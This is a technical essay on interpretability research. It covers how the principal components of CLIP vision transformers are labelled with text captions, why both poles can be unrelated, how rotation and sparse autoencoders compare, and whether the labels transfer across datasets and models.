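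Nearest-text retrieval gave very coherent sets but reconstructed the vectors poorly, and adding more texts hardly helped. This is the paraphrase problem again, measured on actual CLIP weights. Ordinary matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well, but its sets were less coherent, even with only five texts. COMP came between the two on both measures, and the researchers consider it the best compromise.

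The coherence ratings don't show that the singular vectors themselves have coherent meanings, because COMP favors texts that resemble one another and would presumably return a fairly coherent set for a random vector too. Ordinary matching pursuit doesn't select for similarity, so its sets are a fairer test, and the language model rated them lower.

Fidelity also needs a baseline, because a huge pool of texts can approximate almost any vector. If 1.35 million texts pointed evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.17 and would explain 3% of its squared length. Five steps of matching pursuit would explain roughly 14%, a cosine similarity of nearly 0.4, and fifty steps would explain well over half. ConceptNet's texts are less varied, so the true figures are probably lower, but measuring them would require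 running the algorithm on random directions. For the same reason, ConceptNet's better reconstructions mean little when compared with those from the smaller pools of TextSpan and SpLiCE, which have 3,498 and 15,000 entries.

Even with 50 texts, no method reproduced all the vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* suggests that some vectors carry content with no counterpart in language. But replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions barely changed classification accuracy on several image collections, so what the reconstructions miss seems to matter little for classification.

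Both fidelity and coherence improved steadily from layer 20 to layer 23. According to the paper, this may be because ConceptNet consists mostly of high-level concepts or because the final projection fits earlier layers less well. Direct projection already works less well at layer 20 than at layer 23, so there is little reason to trust it at layer 12.

In a second test, the researchers searched a large web collection for the images whose class tokens had the largest projection onto each singular vector. A language model that can process images then rated how well the texts matched them. SITH's ratings were consistently high in all four layers and highest in the last. TextSpan's were lower, both with its own pool and with ConceptNet. This comparison favours SITH, because the images were chosen for a single direction within a head, while TextSpan describes the whole head. The test also didn't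 include nearest-text retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a coherent set of texts fits the images better than the single nearest caption.

SITH's way of mapping its vectors into the joint space has a further problem. It puts each singular vector through the final normalisation as if it were an activation, scales the result to length 1 and subtracts the mean image embedding. (That mean comes from 12 million web images, so the labels depend on data even though the directions don't.) Subtracting the mean is right for an image, but for a direction it adds the same unrelated vector every time. This pulls both poles towards the same captions, as the bias term Pβ can in naive direct projection. The subtraction is best left out when applying the method to principal components.

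### From single heads to the whole residual stream

After the last layer, the class token of ViT-L/14 is the sum of its starting value, 384 head outputs and 24 MLP outputs. If C_h is the covariance matrix of part h, and C_gh the covariance between parts g and h, then the covariance of the stream is

$$C = \sum_h C_h + \sum_{g\neq h} C_{gh}$$

The second sum can put a direction at the top that isn't important in any single head. Suppose each of the 64 heads in the last four layers writes its own theme with a variance of 5, and every head also writes along one shared direction with a variance of 1. In each head, the theme is the first component and the shared direction comes later. In the sum, each theme still has a variance of 5, because only one head writes it. The shared direction has a variance of 64 if the heads' contributions are uncorrelated and 64² = 4,096 if they are perfectly correlated.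 It would then be the first component of the stream, even though TextSpan might not have listed it for any head until the second text or later.

The studies of heads also don't cover everything in the sum. The MLPs had little direct effect on ImageNet accuracy, but they can still contribute a lot of variance. According to Basile and colleagues, MLP outputs are more entangled and harder to interpret than those of heads, because each MLP mixes the outputs of several heads. They also found that some heads or groups of heads match textual attributes more precisely than the model's complete output does, and they improved classification by reweighting the heads' components. This suggests that captions for the whole stream will be vaguer than captions for a head that closely matches an attribute.

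SITH's image test provides the most encouraging evidence for the residual stream. It defined each direction from the weights of one head, but ranked the images by their complete class token at that layer, which includes the contributions of all the other heads and the MLPs. The images still matched the texts, so some meaningful directions remain readable in the sum. Principal component analysis may not find them, however, because it chooses directions by their variance in the sum, without considering the heads separately.

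For a particular component, one can check how much the evidence on heads applies. The component score is the sum of what each part of the model contributes to it, so its variance splits exactly:

$$\lambda_k = \sum_h \mathrm{cov}\big(u_k\cdot x^{(h)},\; u_k\cdot x\big)$$

Here x is the class token's vector and x^(h) is what part h of the model added to it. If λ_k is 10 and two heads with TextSpan labels about colours contribute 6 and 3 of it, those labels independently support a caption about colour. If hundreds of heads and MLPs each contribute a small share of the 10, the results on specialised heads don't support the caption.

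## Why the two poles often have unrelated meanings

Principal component analysis finds a line along which the images spread out. It doesn't require the two ends to have opposite meanings, though a label such as "food versus sport" makes a component sound like a scale between opposites. Both directions along the line are equally good answers, since Cu = λu implies C(−u) = λ(−u). With a linear map into the joint space, the negative pole's label is the caption in the pool least similar to the carried component w, which is the last caption in the positive pole's ranking.

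A caption can come last in a ranking without being the opposite of anything. Suppose w stands for tigers. Most captions have nothing to do with tigers, so their scores lie close together, and incidental differences in wording determine which one comes last. The last caption might be about a spreadsheet in one pool and a wedding cake in another. Bhalla and colleagues similarly explain that SpLiCE, their sparse text code, allows only positive weights because a concept like "tiger" has no natural counterpart, whereas "day" has "night".

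The images at the negative end may have just as little in common. Suppose 2% of the images show a tiger and have a value of 1 along the tiger direction, while the rest have a value of 0. Centring turns these values into scores of 0.98 and −0.02. No caption can sum up the negative pole, because it contains every image without a tiger, while the positive pole contains only tigers.

### Food at one end, sport at the other

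Two unrelated concepts can also land at opposite poles because they rarely appear in the same picture. Suppose every image in a collection shows exactly one of three things: food (50% of the images), sport (30%) or a street (20%). The model represents them along three perpendicular axes, so a food image is (1, 0, 0), a sport image (0, 1, 0) and a street image (0, 0, 1). With p as the vector of shares, the covariance matrix is

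$$C = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.15 & -0.10\\ -0.15 & 0.21 & -0.06\\ -0.10 & -0.06 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries are negative because an image that shows food never shows sport or a street. The eigenvalues are 0.388, 0.232 and 0, so two components account for all the variance. If the captions "food", "sport" and "street" lie exactly along the three axes, their similarities to the components and the images' scores are as follows.

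| Category | Similarity of its caption to component 1 | Score of its images on component 1 | Similarity of its caption to component 2 | Score of its images on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sport | −0.60 | −0.77 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Street | −0.19 | −0.36 | −0.80 | −0.92 |

Nearest-caption retrieval would label the poles of the first component "food" and "sport", and both labels accurately describe the images at those ends. But the model in this example represents food and sport in directions at right angles, not in opposite ones. They fall at opposite poles because each image in the collection belongs to only one category. If streets made up 30% of the images and sport only 20%, the negative pole would be labelled "street" instead, even with the same model.

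There is a general rule behind this. Rank any number of such categories by how common they are, with no two equally common. Each eigenvalue above zero then lies between two neighbouring shares (here 0.388 lies between 0.5 and 0.3), and solving for the eigenvectors gives

$$v_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i-\lambda}$$

Categories with a share above λ get one sign and those below it get the other. On each side, the category whose share is closest to λ gets the largest value. The first component therefore pairs the most common category with the second most common, the second component pairs the second with the third, and so on. With a fourth, rarer category, such as animals, the labels would be "food/sport", "sport/street" and "street/animals". These contrasts only reflect how often each kind of picture occurs, though a reader could easily invent an explanation for each one.

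In real collections, categories overlap and the model represents some more strongly than others, so the order won't be this neat. The covariance is still negative for any two subjects that tend not to appear in the same picture, which must include most pairs in a collection like ImageNet, where each photograph usually has one main object.

### Antonyms in CLIP's text space

Even concepts that have an opposite may not behave like opposites in CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues embedded 71 pairs of antonyms from MIT States, an image collection that labels objects with their states, and measured the cosine similarity within each pair. They also put "not" before every word in their own vocabulary and compared each word with its negated version.

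| Pair | Average similarity, raw embeddings | Average similarity, centred embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Word and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Word and "not" + word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Vectors in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Raw text embeddings can hardly reach −1 because they all share a large component, so the centred column is the fairer test. After centring, two unrelated texts have an average similarity of about 0. Antonym pairs are slightly more similar on average, presumably because antonyms occur in similar contexts. The standard deviation across the pairs was 0.22, so some antonyms probably have a negative similarity, but −1 is five standard deviations from the average.

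What this means for a component depends on what the component represents. If w lies along the word "bright" alone, a typical antonym scores about +0.14 on it. "Dark" would then be on the same side as "bright", and some other text would label the negative pole. If w lies along the difference between the two embeddings, the result is different. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the scores along their difference are

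$$w\cdot t_1 = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}, \qquad w\cdot t_2 = -\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

With c = 0.14, this gives 0.66 and −0.66, so both words would probably rank near the top of their lists. The antonym test therefore doesn't rule out components with opposites at their two ends. But the formula gives ±0.71 for two unrelated words (c = 0), so a pair like "food" and "sport" can fit the ends of a component slightly better than a typical pair of antonyms. High scores at both ends are therefore not evidence that the two words are opposites.

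The result for negated words points to a more practical problem. Many components do have a pole that means the absence of something, such as people. A caption like "no people" describes that pole, but its embedding probably lies close to that of "people", so it would rank near the wrong pole. Bhalla and colleagues found that a word and its negation are on average more similar than a COCO photograph and its own caption. Texts that describe the absence in positive terms, such as "an empty street", are safer for the caption pool.

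### When a component does have two ends

A two-ended label suits some components. Every photograph has some level of brightness, which varies continuously from dark to bright. Indoor versus outdoor is closer to an either-or distinction, but porches, covered markets and views through a window fall in between. In both cases, a single question ("how bright?" or "how enclosed?") applies to images at both ends and in the middle.

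To check a real component, one can pick images at evenly spaced scores from one pole to the other, shuffle them, and ask someone to sort them by the proposed scale. If the order roughly matches the scores, the two-ended label is reasonable. Intermediate scores alone don't justify the label. In the three-category example, street images score −0.36, between sport and food, even though streets aren't between the two in meaning.

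The distribution of the scores gives a first impression of a component's meaning. Exclusive categories produce separate clumps, and a rare concept such as the tiger produces a long tail on one side and a heap near zero on the other. A scale like brightness should produce one broad hump centred near zero, but so should a sum of many small unrelated effects, so a hump alone isn't enough to establish the meaning.

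Another check is to score paired captions such as "a bright photo of a kitchen" and "a dark photo of a kitchen", subtract the second score from the first, and repeat with a beach, a dog, a car and so on. The subtraction largely cancels the effect of the subject. If the difference has the same sign for nearly every subject, the component is at least consistent with a scale from dark to bright. If it's positive for kitchens and negative for beaches, "bright" was probably in the label because of something else in the bright pictures.

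Uselis and colleagues found that ordered attributes such as size can take up several dimensions, so even a real scale may not show up as a single component. The images then follow a curve, and one component could separate small from large while the next separates medium from both. The poles of the second component would be hard to name, even though size is a simple attribute.

### Separate labels and one-ended labels

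The simplest remedy is to label each pole separately and join the labels with "versus" only when there is evidence that the poles form a scale. Sparse text codes with positive weights help because they give each pole its own set of texts. Labelling should also allow a pole to have no label. For the tiger component, the correct description is "tiger" at one pole and no label at the other.

Labelling only one end is riskier when the choice of end is arbitrary. SITH, the method in *From Weights to Concepts*, describes the singular vectors of attention heads with positive weights, so each description covers one end. For one vector in layer 22, the texts are about winter and include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They don't reveal whether the other end would be about summer, about indoor scenes or about nothing in particular. Reversing both singular vectors of a pair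 leaves the head's matrix unchanged:

$$\sigma_i\,(-u_i)(-v_i)^{\top} = \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

If the signs were reversed, the label would describe the other end, and the winter texts wouldn't appear. Labelling both ends of a principal component doubles the compute, but the search is small, so there is little reason to label only one.

### Rotating the components

Separate labels don't help if the components themselves are mixtures. In the three-category example, two components describe food, sport and streets, and neither has an axis for any one of them. Varimax, a technique from factor analysis, looks for better axes by rotating the leading components within the space they span. If z_iℓ is the score of image i on axis ℓ after the rotation, Varimax maximises

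$$\sum_{\ell}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i\ell}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

This is the variance of the squared scores on each axis, summed over the axes. It is high when a few images have large scores on an axis and the others score near zero. In the example, before centring, the axes for food, sport and street give a total of 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62. No rotation gives a higher total, so Varimax recovers the three categories exactly. The two principal components, together with the direction perpendicular to both, give a total of only about 0.10.

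Centring makes it harder to match perpendicular axes to categories, because it removes one dimension. Three equally common categories become three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and perpendicular axes can't match them all. The problem shrinks as the number of categories grows. With fifty equally common categories, the angle between any two is about 91 degrees, so perpendicular axes can fit them almost perfectly. For an encoder that represents hundreds of subjects, it makes sense to centre the data and then rotate.

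*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* applied Varimax to CLIP's output embeddings, not to the residual stream, and didn't centre them first, so some labels may describe what all the images share. The study first tested whether the embeddings had any preferred axes. It compared each image's original scores on the singular directions with a randomly rotated version, using a different rotation for each image. Rotation keeps the length of each image's set of scores but removes any preference for particular directions. For ImageNet photographs in ViT-L/14, the original scores had far more structure than the rotated ones. For images of pure noise, the original and rotated scores were indistinguishable (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on two measures). Principal component analysis can't detect this structure on its own because it uses only variances and covariances.

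The study also proves that Varimax finds the right axes if the amounts of the concepts are independent of one another and their distributions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Concepts that are absent from most images and strong in a few are likely to meet the second condition. Categories that exclude each other are not independent, but the rotation still works in the example, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

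The evidence that rotation improves the labels is thin. The researchers decomposed the ImageNet validation images into 50 concepts with ViT-B/32, labelled the high end of each with the closest texts from the ChatGPT pool of Gandelsman and colleagues, and showed two of them next to unrotated singular directions. They chose one by hand to show the method at its best. Its rotated texts are all about butterflies feeding, while the unrotated ones include a rain barrel, a room divider and the Gulf of Mexico as well as a monarch butterfly. They drew the other concept at random. They describe its images as screws, where the unrotated direction mixed screws and knitwear, but the texts improved much less. The rotated list includes drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set, and the unrotated one includes drumsticks, a bayonet lug, popsicles and bristles.

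A larger experiment supports using the rotated directions. Removing the directions related to backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds images from 38.1% to 60.7%, while keeping all 50 gave 39.0%. But the study doesn't report the effect of removing background directions from the unrotated set, so it doesn't show whether the rotation contributed to the gain.

Varimax also leaves the sign of each axis undetermined because it squares the scores, and the theorem allows any axis to be reversed. But if the rotation has worked, one end of the axis has a long tail of high scores, and the other has almost only images that lack the concept. One can then orient each axis so that the long tail is positive and label only that end. Rotation still has two other drawbacks, since the scores on different axes become correlated and the result depends on how many components were rotated.

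### Features with only one end

In the usual sparse autoencoders, a feature's activation is never negative, so the feature describes only the presence of something and has no second pole to label. The autoencoder can also learn many more features than the space has dimensions, so it could give food, sport and streets one feature each instead of making them share an axis.

*From What to How* compared such features with principal components and individual neurons for the class token after CLIP's last layer. The researchers labelled each feature by averaging the image embeddings of the pictures that activated it most and choosing the nearest category name from ImageNet-21k, a much longer list than the usual ImageNet classes. In ViT-L/14, the features received 5,363 different labels and the principal components fewer than 500. The neurons also covered a less diverse set of concepts than the features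 did.

Much of this gap arises because the count started from 17,455 features, whereas there can be at most 1,024 principal components. There were about 0.31 different labels per feature, and there may have been more per component, since the reported figure is only "fewer than 500". If the researchers ranked images for the components in the same way as for the features, they also labelled only one pole of each component. A fairer comparison would label both poles of each component and use an equal number of features.

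A different label also isn't necessarily a good one. Dreyer and colleagues measured how similar the top images for each feature looked, and most features scored unexpectedly low. Features with stronger activations tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.75). So the count shows that an autoencoder can cover a wider vocabulary than principal components, but not that 5,363 features each have a clear meaning.

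The drawback of one-sided features is that they split scales whose ends are real opposites. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that, in language models, a concept such as male against female needs one direction with two signs, and that forbidding negative activations either turns it into two features or loses one side. A common type of autoencoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the k largest in absolute value, so it can keep negative activations too. One of its features has a positive activation on "man" and a negative one on "woman" in sentences that differ only in that word. Across four language models and seven tasks, AbsTopK outperformed two standard types of autoencoder. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also proposes features that can take both signs.

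*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) partly explains when each design is appropriate. It works out the best possible autoencoder for the simplest case, data consisting of a single number. If that number is zero more than half the time, the best autoencoder uses one feature. If the number is usually not zero and activations can't be negative, the best autoencoder uses two features that point in exactly opposite directions.

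For images, this suggests that tigers would get a single feature, because most pictures contain none, and brightness would get a pair of opposite features, because every picture has some. A pair of nearly opposite features close to a principal component would then suggest that images vary in both directions from a middle value. It wouldn't prove that the two ends belong to one scale, because the theory concerns how often a number is zero, not what it means. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points can also learn substantially different features, whereas principal component analysis returns the same axes, apart from their signs, whenever the variances are clearly distinct.

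### Labelling both ends of a language model's components

Another way to label a component is to push a model in both directions along it and compare the outputs. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, did this with language models, so their results aren't evidence about CLIP. They sampled 30 answers to the same prompt, averaged the model's internal activations over each answer, and kept the first two principal components of the 30 averages. To label a component v, they generated text while adding 0.6v to the activations, and again while subtracting it. They gave both texts to a second language model and prompted it for one word, such as "formality", for the most prominent difference in style. They then used the same model to pick the text with more of that quality, and chose the component's sign so that the positive direction matched that text.

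This is a sensible way to resolve the arbitrary sign, because the label determines the direction's sign. In the best of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a style setting that human participants had asked for before seeing the results. The criterion was fairly lenient, since related words such as "sarcasm" and "cynicism" could count as a match. People also compared the texts from the two ends with the label, and rated it mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time.

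However, the procedure assumes that the two ends of an axis are related, which a two-ended label needs to establish. The second model has to give one word for the whole axis and can't label the ends as unrelated. Given a recipe and a match report, it would still have to find some difference in style. The researchers also didn't test whether the quality increases steadily as the push gets stronger, so they have no evidence about the middle of the scale. The procedure can go wrong, as it did with DeepSeek-7B-Chat, whose leading components mostly reflected formatting and sentence structure. The labels were often incoherent or about format, and only 35.3% matched what people had asked for.

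A version for CLIP would need images from several points along the component, because CLIP doesn't generate text. The judge should be free to give one scale, two separate labels, or a label for one end only. The choice of images may matter even more. All 30 answers in the language-model study responded to the same prompt, so their subject hardly varied and style was one of the few things that could. In a varied photo collection, most of the variation is in subject. Computing the components from pictures of kitchens alone would remove much of the variation between food, sport and streets, and scales such as brightness or tidiness might then be among the top components.

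## Whether labels carry over to other datasets and models

A label found with one collection of photographs in one CLIP model may not fit another collection or another model. Three properties are easy to confuse: whether the captions at one pole are consistent with each other in every model tested, whether a component stays the same when the images change, and whether two models share a component.

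A component can have coherent captions, a counterpart in other models, or stability across datasets without having the other two. Suppose the captions at the positive pole of component 3 are about beaches in ViT-B/32 and about trains in ViT-L/14. The captions are coherent in both models, but the models don't share the component. Two models could also order the same images the same way along a component whose captions are incoherent in both, because the caption pool lacks the right text. And a component could reappear with every new set of photographs in one model but have no counterpart in any other.

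A table with a row for "component 3, positive pole" and a column for each model would be hard to interpret, because the sign is arbitrary, so the row may mix opposite ends, and the number 3 is only a rank. Requiring coherent captions in every model is also a strict test. If each pole had a 70% chance of coherent captions in any one model, independently of the others, only about 17% of the rows would be coherent in all of five models. The coherence ratings in *From Weights to Concepts* cover the head weights of a single model, so they can't show whether coherence holds across models.

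### When two variances are nearly equal

Even a small change in the images can alter a component if its variance is close to that of its neighbour. Suppose two components have variances of 1.02 and 1.00. A second set of images gives the same variances along these two axes, but also a covariance of 0.02 between them:

$$C' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & 0.02\\ 0.02 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it, the angle θ between the old axes and the new ones satisfies

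$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a-c}$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.04/0.02 = 2, so the axes turn by about 32 degrees. With variances of 2 and 1, the same disturbance would turn them by about 1 degree.

Rotating the first two components by 32 degrees within their plane is enough to change their labels. The new first component is 0.85 times the old first plus 0.53 times the old second. If the old components stood for food and night scenes, captions about night would move up the first component's list, and captions about food would move towards the negative pole of the second.

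A covariance of 0.02 can arise by chance in a sample of ordinary images. If the two scores are independent, the covariance measured on n images has a standard deviation of √(λ₁λ₂/n), which is about 0.02 for n = 2,500. Drawing another 2,500 photographs from the same source could therefore turn the axes this far. Reducing the typical turn to 5 degrees would take roughly 335,000 images.

In this example, the two components turn within the plane that contains them, so the plane stays the same. If two components have variances that are close to each other but far from all the rest, it makes more sense to label their plane than to label each component. One can rank the centred captions by the length of their projection onto the plane, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes within it.

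### A different set of images

Within one model, components from two image sets lie in the same space, so their cosine similarity (ignoring the sign) measures how well they match. It is best to compare each component with every component from the other set, not just the one of the same rank, because a distinction that is rarer in the new set can rank much lower.

Comparing two random halves of the original collection shows how much the components differ because of sampling. Any further change with a new collection is probably due to its content. In the earlier example, where food and indoor settings had a correlation of 0.5, the first component was a mixture 27 degrees from the food direction. If the new collection contained as many pictures of food outdoors as indoors, the correlation could vanish, and the first component would then be food alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the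 old one. More images of the original kind would not remove this difference, because each component is correct for its own collection.

### Matching components between models

Component 3 in one model may not match component 3 in another, even if both models represent the same distinctions, because components are numbered in order of variance. Suppose food, indoor settings and colour have variances of 4, 3 and 2 in one model and 4, 2 and 3 in the other. Component 3 is then colour in the first model and indoor settings in the second.

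Components from two models can be matched by running the same images through both and correlating the component scores. Cosine similarity between the components doesn't work, because a component has 768 numbers in ViT-B/32 and 1,024 in ViT-L/14, and there is no reason to expect the coordinates of separately trained models to correspond even when the models are the same size. If r_kj, the correlation between component k in model A and component j in model B, is near 1 or −1, the two components arrange the images in nearly the same way. A negative value means only that their signs differ.

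The scores on different principal components of the same model are uncorrelated over the images used to compute them. The sum

$$\sum_j r_{kj}^2$$

is therefore the share of component k's variance that a linear combination of model B's components can predict. If component 3 in model A has a correlation of 0.7 with both component 3 and component 4 in model B, neither is a very good match, but together they account for 98% of its variance. Model B has the same information and divides it between two axes.

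This sum should be checked on new images because it can be large by chance. With m components and n images, unrelated scores give a sum of about m/(n − 1). For 1,000 images, that is 5% with 50 components and 77% with 768. Searching every pair of layers for the best match makes chance matches even more likely.

Another option is to compare whole subspaces. If V₁ and V₂ each contain p perpendicular unit vectors from the same space, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁ … θ_p between the two subspaces. The average

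$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\cos^2\theta_i$$

is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space give about p/d. For the noise directions of ViT-L/14 in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, chance would give only about 21%, far below the overlap of more than 90% across ImageNet classes.

Between models, the matrix of correlations r_kj takes the place of V₁ᵀV₂. Suppose that for two components in each model it is

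$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71\\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values are 1, so the two planes carry the same information about the images, even though no single entry in the matrix suggests a close match. Model B's axes are rotated 45 degrees relative to model A's. The best place to set p is where the variances drop sharply, because a cut between two nearly equal components could make matching models look different. The average also gives a component with very little variance as much weight as one with a lot.

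### Why labels are a poor way to match components

The same component may get different labels in two models because each model embeds the captions with its own text encoder. If "a plate of pasta" has a similarity of 0.151 in one model and "a restaurant table" has 0.149, a slight difference between the text encoders is enough to reverse their ranking. Labels can also differ because the caption pools differ. Comparing the scores of all captions in a shared pool is safer than comparing the top few, but the text encoders still affect the result.

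Components in two models can also share a label but respond to different things. If the candidate captions are all object names, "umbrella" could label a component that responds to rainy weather in one model and a component that responds to umbrellas in the other. Their scores would differ on pictures of a wet street without an umbrella or a sunny beach with one.

To remove differences between text encoders from the comparison, a fixed reference model can be used to label each component from its highest-scoring images, much as *From What to How* did for sparse-autoencoder features. These labels describe the images at the pole rather than the direction itself, so this method can supplement matching by scores but can't replace it.

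### Dimensions that recur across vision models

The largest relevant study didn't use principal components. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for shared dimensions in 162 models, including several CLIP models. They used 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, and took the activations of each model's second-to-last layer. For each model they computed the similarity between every pair of images and approximated the resulting matrix S by

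$$S \approx WW^{\top}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

W has a row for each image and a column for each of 50 dimensions. Each entry measures how strongly an image expresses a dimension. No entry can be negative, so each dimension has only a positive end.

To find out whether a dimension recurs in other models, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another. They computed the squared cosine similarity of each pair over the images, corrected it for chance similarity, and averaged the result over all the other models. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means a perfect match in every model.

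The scores range continuously from 0.0003 to 0.54, so they don't give a clear count of recurring dimensions. Repeated runs on the same model reached a median agreement of only 0.84, which limits how high the scores could go. The most widely shared dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. That is substantial for such varied models, but they are far from sharing a common set of 50 dimensions.

Recurring dimensions were much easier to interpret. People looked at the 64 top images for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the images shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. For about 80% of the dimensions that recurred most, they found a common concept, with or without a common appearance. Mahner and colleagues found the same link at three earlier depths, with more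 conceptual content in deeper layers.

The collection may have made object categories more likely to emerge, because it has the same number of pictures for each one. When the researchers switched to a set of cluttered scenes, the models' ranking by average recurrence stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.81). This suggests that the comparison between models holds up across image sets, but it doesn't show that the individual dimensions stayed the same.

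How much a dimension contributed to a model's similarity matrix was almost uncorrelated with how widely it recurred (r = 0.01). If something similar holds for variance in the residual stream, the leading principal components are no more likely to be shared than later ones. This is an extrapolation, since the dimensions in this study are neither perpendicular nor ranked by variance.

Accuracy on ImageNet and the number of parameters didn't predict a model's average recurrence either, and the study found no significant effect of architecture. The evidence on training objectives is less clear. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, the type of task made a large difference, and recognising objects or scenes gave the most widely shared dimensions. A comparison of CLIP with two other objectives found no significant difference, but it included only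 nine models and could easily have missed a real difference. Average recurrence correlated most strongly with how well a model predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (0.74) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76).

Seven of the models were ViT-L/14 CLIPs that differed only in their training data. Their average recurrence varied less than that of seven models picked at random (p = 0.009). The test compared only these averages, which can be similar even when the models have different dimensions, so it doesn't show that the seven share the same ones.

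### Agreement on word pairs

In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) started from words instead of dimensions. They compared six image-text encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14 and the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, on 4,950 untextured grey 3D objects such as chairs, bottles and cars. In each encoder, they subtracted one adjective's text embedding from its opposite's and scored every object's image embedding along the resulting direction. They then computed the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of encoders.

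The adjective pairs were of three kinds. Geometric pairs describe visible shape, affective pairs describe the impression an object makes, and unrelated pairs have no plausible connection to a grey shape. The table shows the average agreement. The values in the fourth column are corrected for noise from the choice of viewpoints, and those in the last column use a direction from one adjective alone.

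| Type of pair | Example | Both adjectives | Corrected for viewpoint noise | One adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Affective | elegant–messy | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated | loud–quiet | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Random directions gave no agreement (−0.003), so the 0.14 for unrelated words is a stricter baseline. Different encoders' scores for how "loud" grey chairs are agree to some extent, even though the word is unrelated to the images. A weak correlation between two models is therefore not enough to show that a label is apt, and cross-model tests of captions should include some irrelevant ones.

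The last column suggests that labels describing only one pole can mislead. When a single adjective was used instead of a pair of opposites, the gap between affective and unrelated words shrank from 0.23 to 0.06. Bux and colleagues attribute this to the large part that all word embeddings share, which cancels out when one opposite is subtracted from the other. Centring the captions might also reduce the problem, but they didn't test that.

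Agreement also depended on the objects. For "luxurious–cheap" it was 0.47 for jars but only 0.10 for bookshelves. To see why, the researchers computed the top 20 principal components of each category's image embeddings and measured how well each word direction d lines up with them:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{20}\rho_k\,(d\cdot u_k)^2$$

Here ρ_k is the share of the variance explained by component u_k. The rank correlation between A and agreement between encoders was 0.72 across the affective pairs and 0.78 across the geometric pairs. Noise accounts for some of the correlation, because objects hardly differ along a low-variance direction and small errors can reorder them. After corrections for noise and the spread of the scores, the correlation for affective pairs was still 0.47.

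This is encouraging for principal components as a group, because word directions that lie within the leading ones tend to order objects similarly in different encoders. It doesn't show that component 5 in one encoder matches any particular component in another, because A stays the same when components with equal variances are rotated within their plane. The study also has no human check, so encoders could produce the same order even if people would reject it.

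Encoders with similar designs don't necessarily agree. CLIP and OpenCLIP have the same type of architecture and training objective, but their agreement on the affective pairs was 0.34, slightly below the average for all encoders. SigLIP2 and ALIGN differ more in design but reached 0.47. However, the word directions were different for each encoder, so the low figure for CLIP and OpenCLIP could come from differences in how they represent the words, the objects or both.

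### Captioned components in different CLIP models

There also appears to be no published test of captioned residual-stream components across CLIP sizes or training sets. The claim that their captions are rarely coherent across models therefore rests on indirect evidence and the argument about order and rotation.

The indirect evidence on whether labels carry over is mixed. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, and describes the resulting concept dictionaries as small and stable. That suggests the four models have a similar kind of structure, but the concepts could still differ. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compared text embeddings from CLIP and two other encoders and found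 that the main clusters in one embedding were poorly separated in another. However, it judged the separation from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, and the clusters were of texts, not images.

The seven ViT-L/14 models studied by Mahner and colleagues could be used to test directly whether labels carry over between models. One could run the same images through all seven, compute the components at each layer, and match them across models by their scores on held-out images. Comparing captions from a shared pool would make sense only after this matching. If matched components got different captions, the cause would probably be the text encoders or the way each component is mapped into the joint space. If hardly any components matched individually but the leading subspaces did, the models would hold much the same information along different axes, and it would be worth trying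 a shared rotation before captioning.

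## Testing a label against images and interventions

A caption on a component can be tested as a prediction about images. If "beach" is the right label for the positive pole, photographs of beaches should have high component scores and most other photographs shouldn't. Altering the component should also affect how CLIP classifies beaches more than how it classifies anything else. Each further check makes a wrong caption less likely to go unnoticed.

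### Looking at held-out images

The simplest check uses images that were not used to compute the components or choose the caption. A researcher sorts them by component score and looks at perhaps 20 random images from each of the top 1%, the scores around zero and the bottom 1%. If the caption describes a beach, beaches should fill the first group and be rare in the other two. If the first group also contains deserts and snowfields, the caption is too narrow. If beaches are just as common around zero, the caption is wrong.

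Many studies use only the few images with the highest activations. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, warn that for neurons these images show only the extreme tail of the activation distribution. A description may fit them well and still miss how the neuron responds to other images. The same applies to components, because most images score far from either pole.

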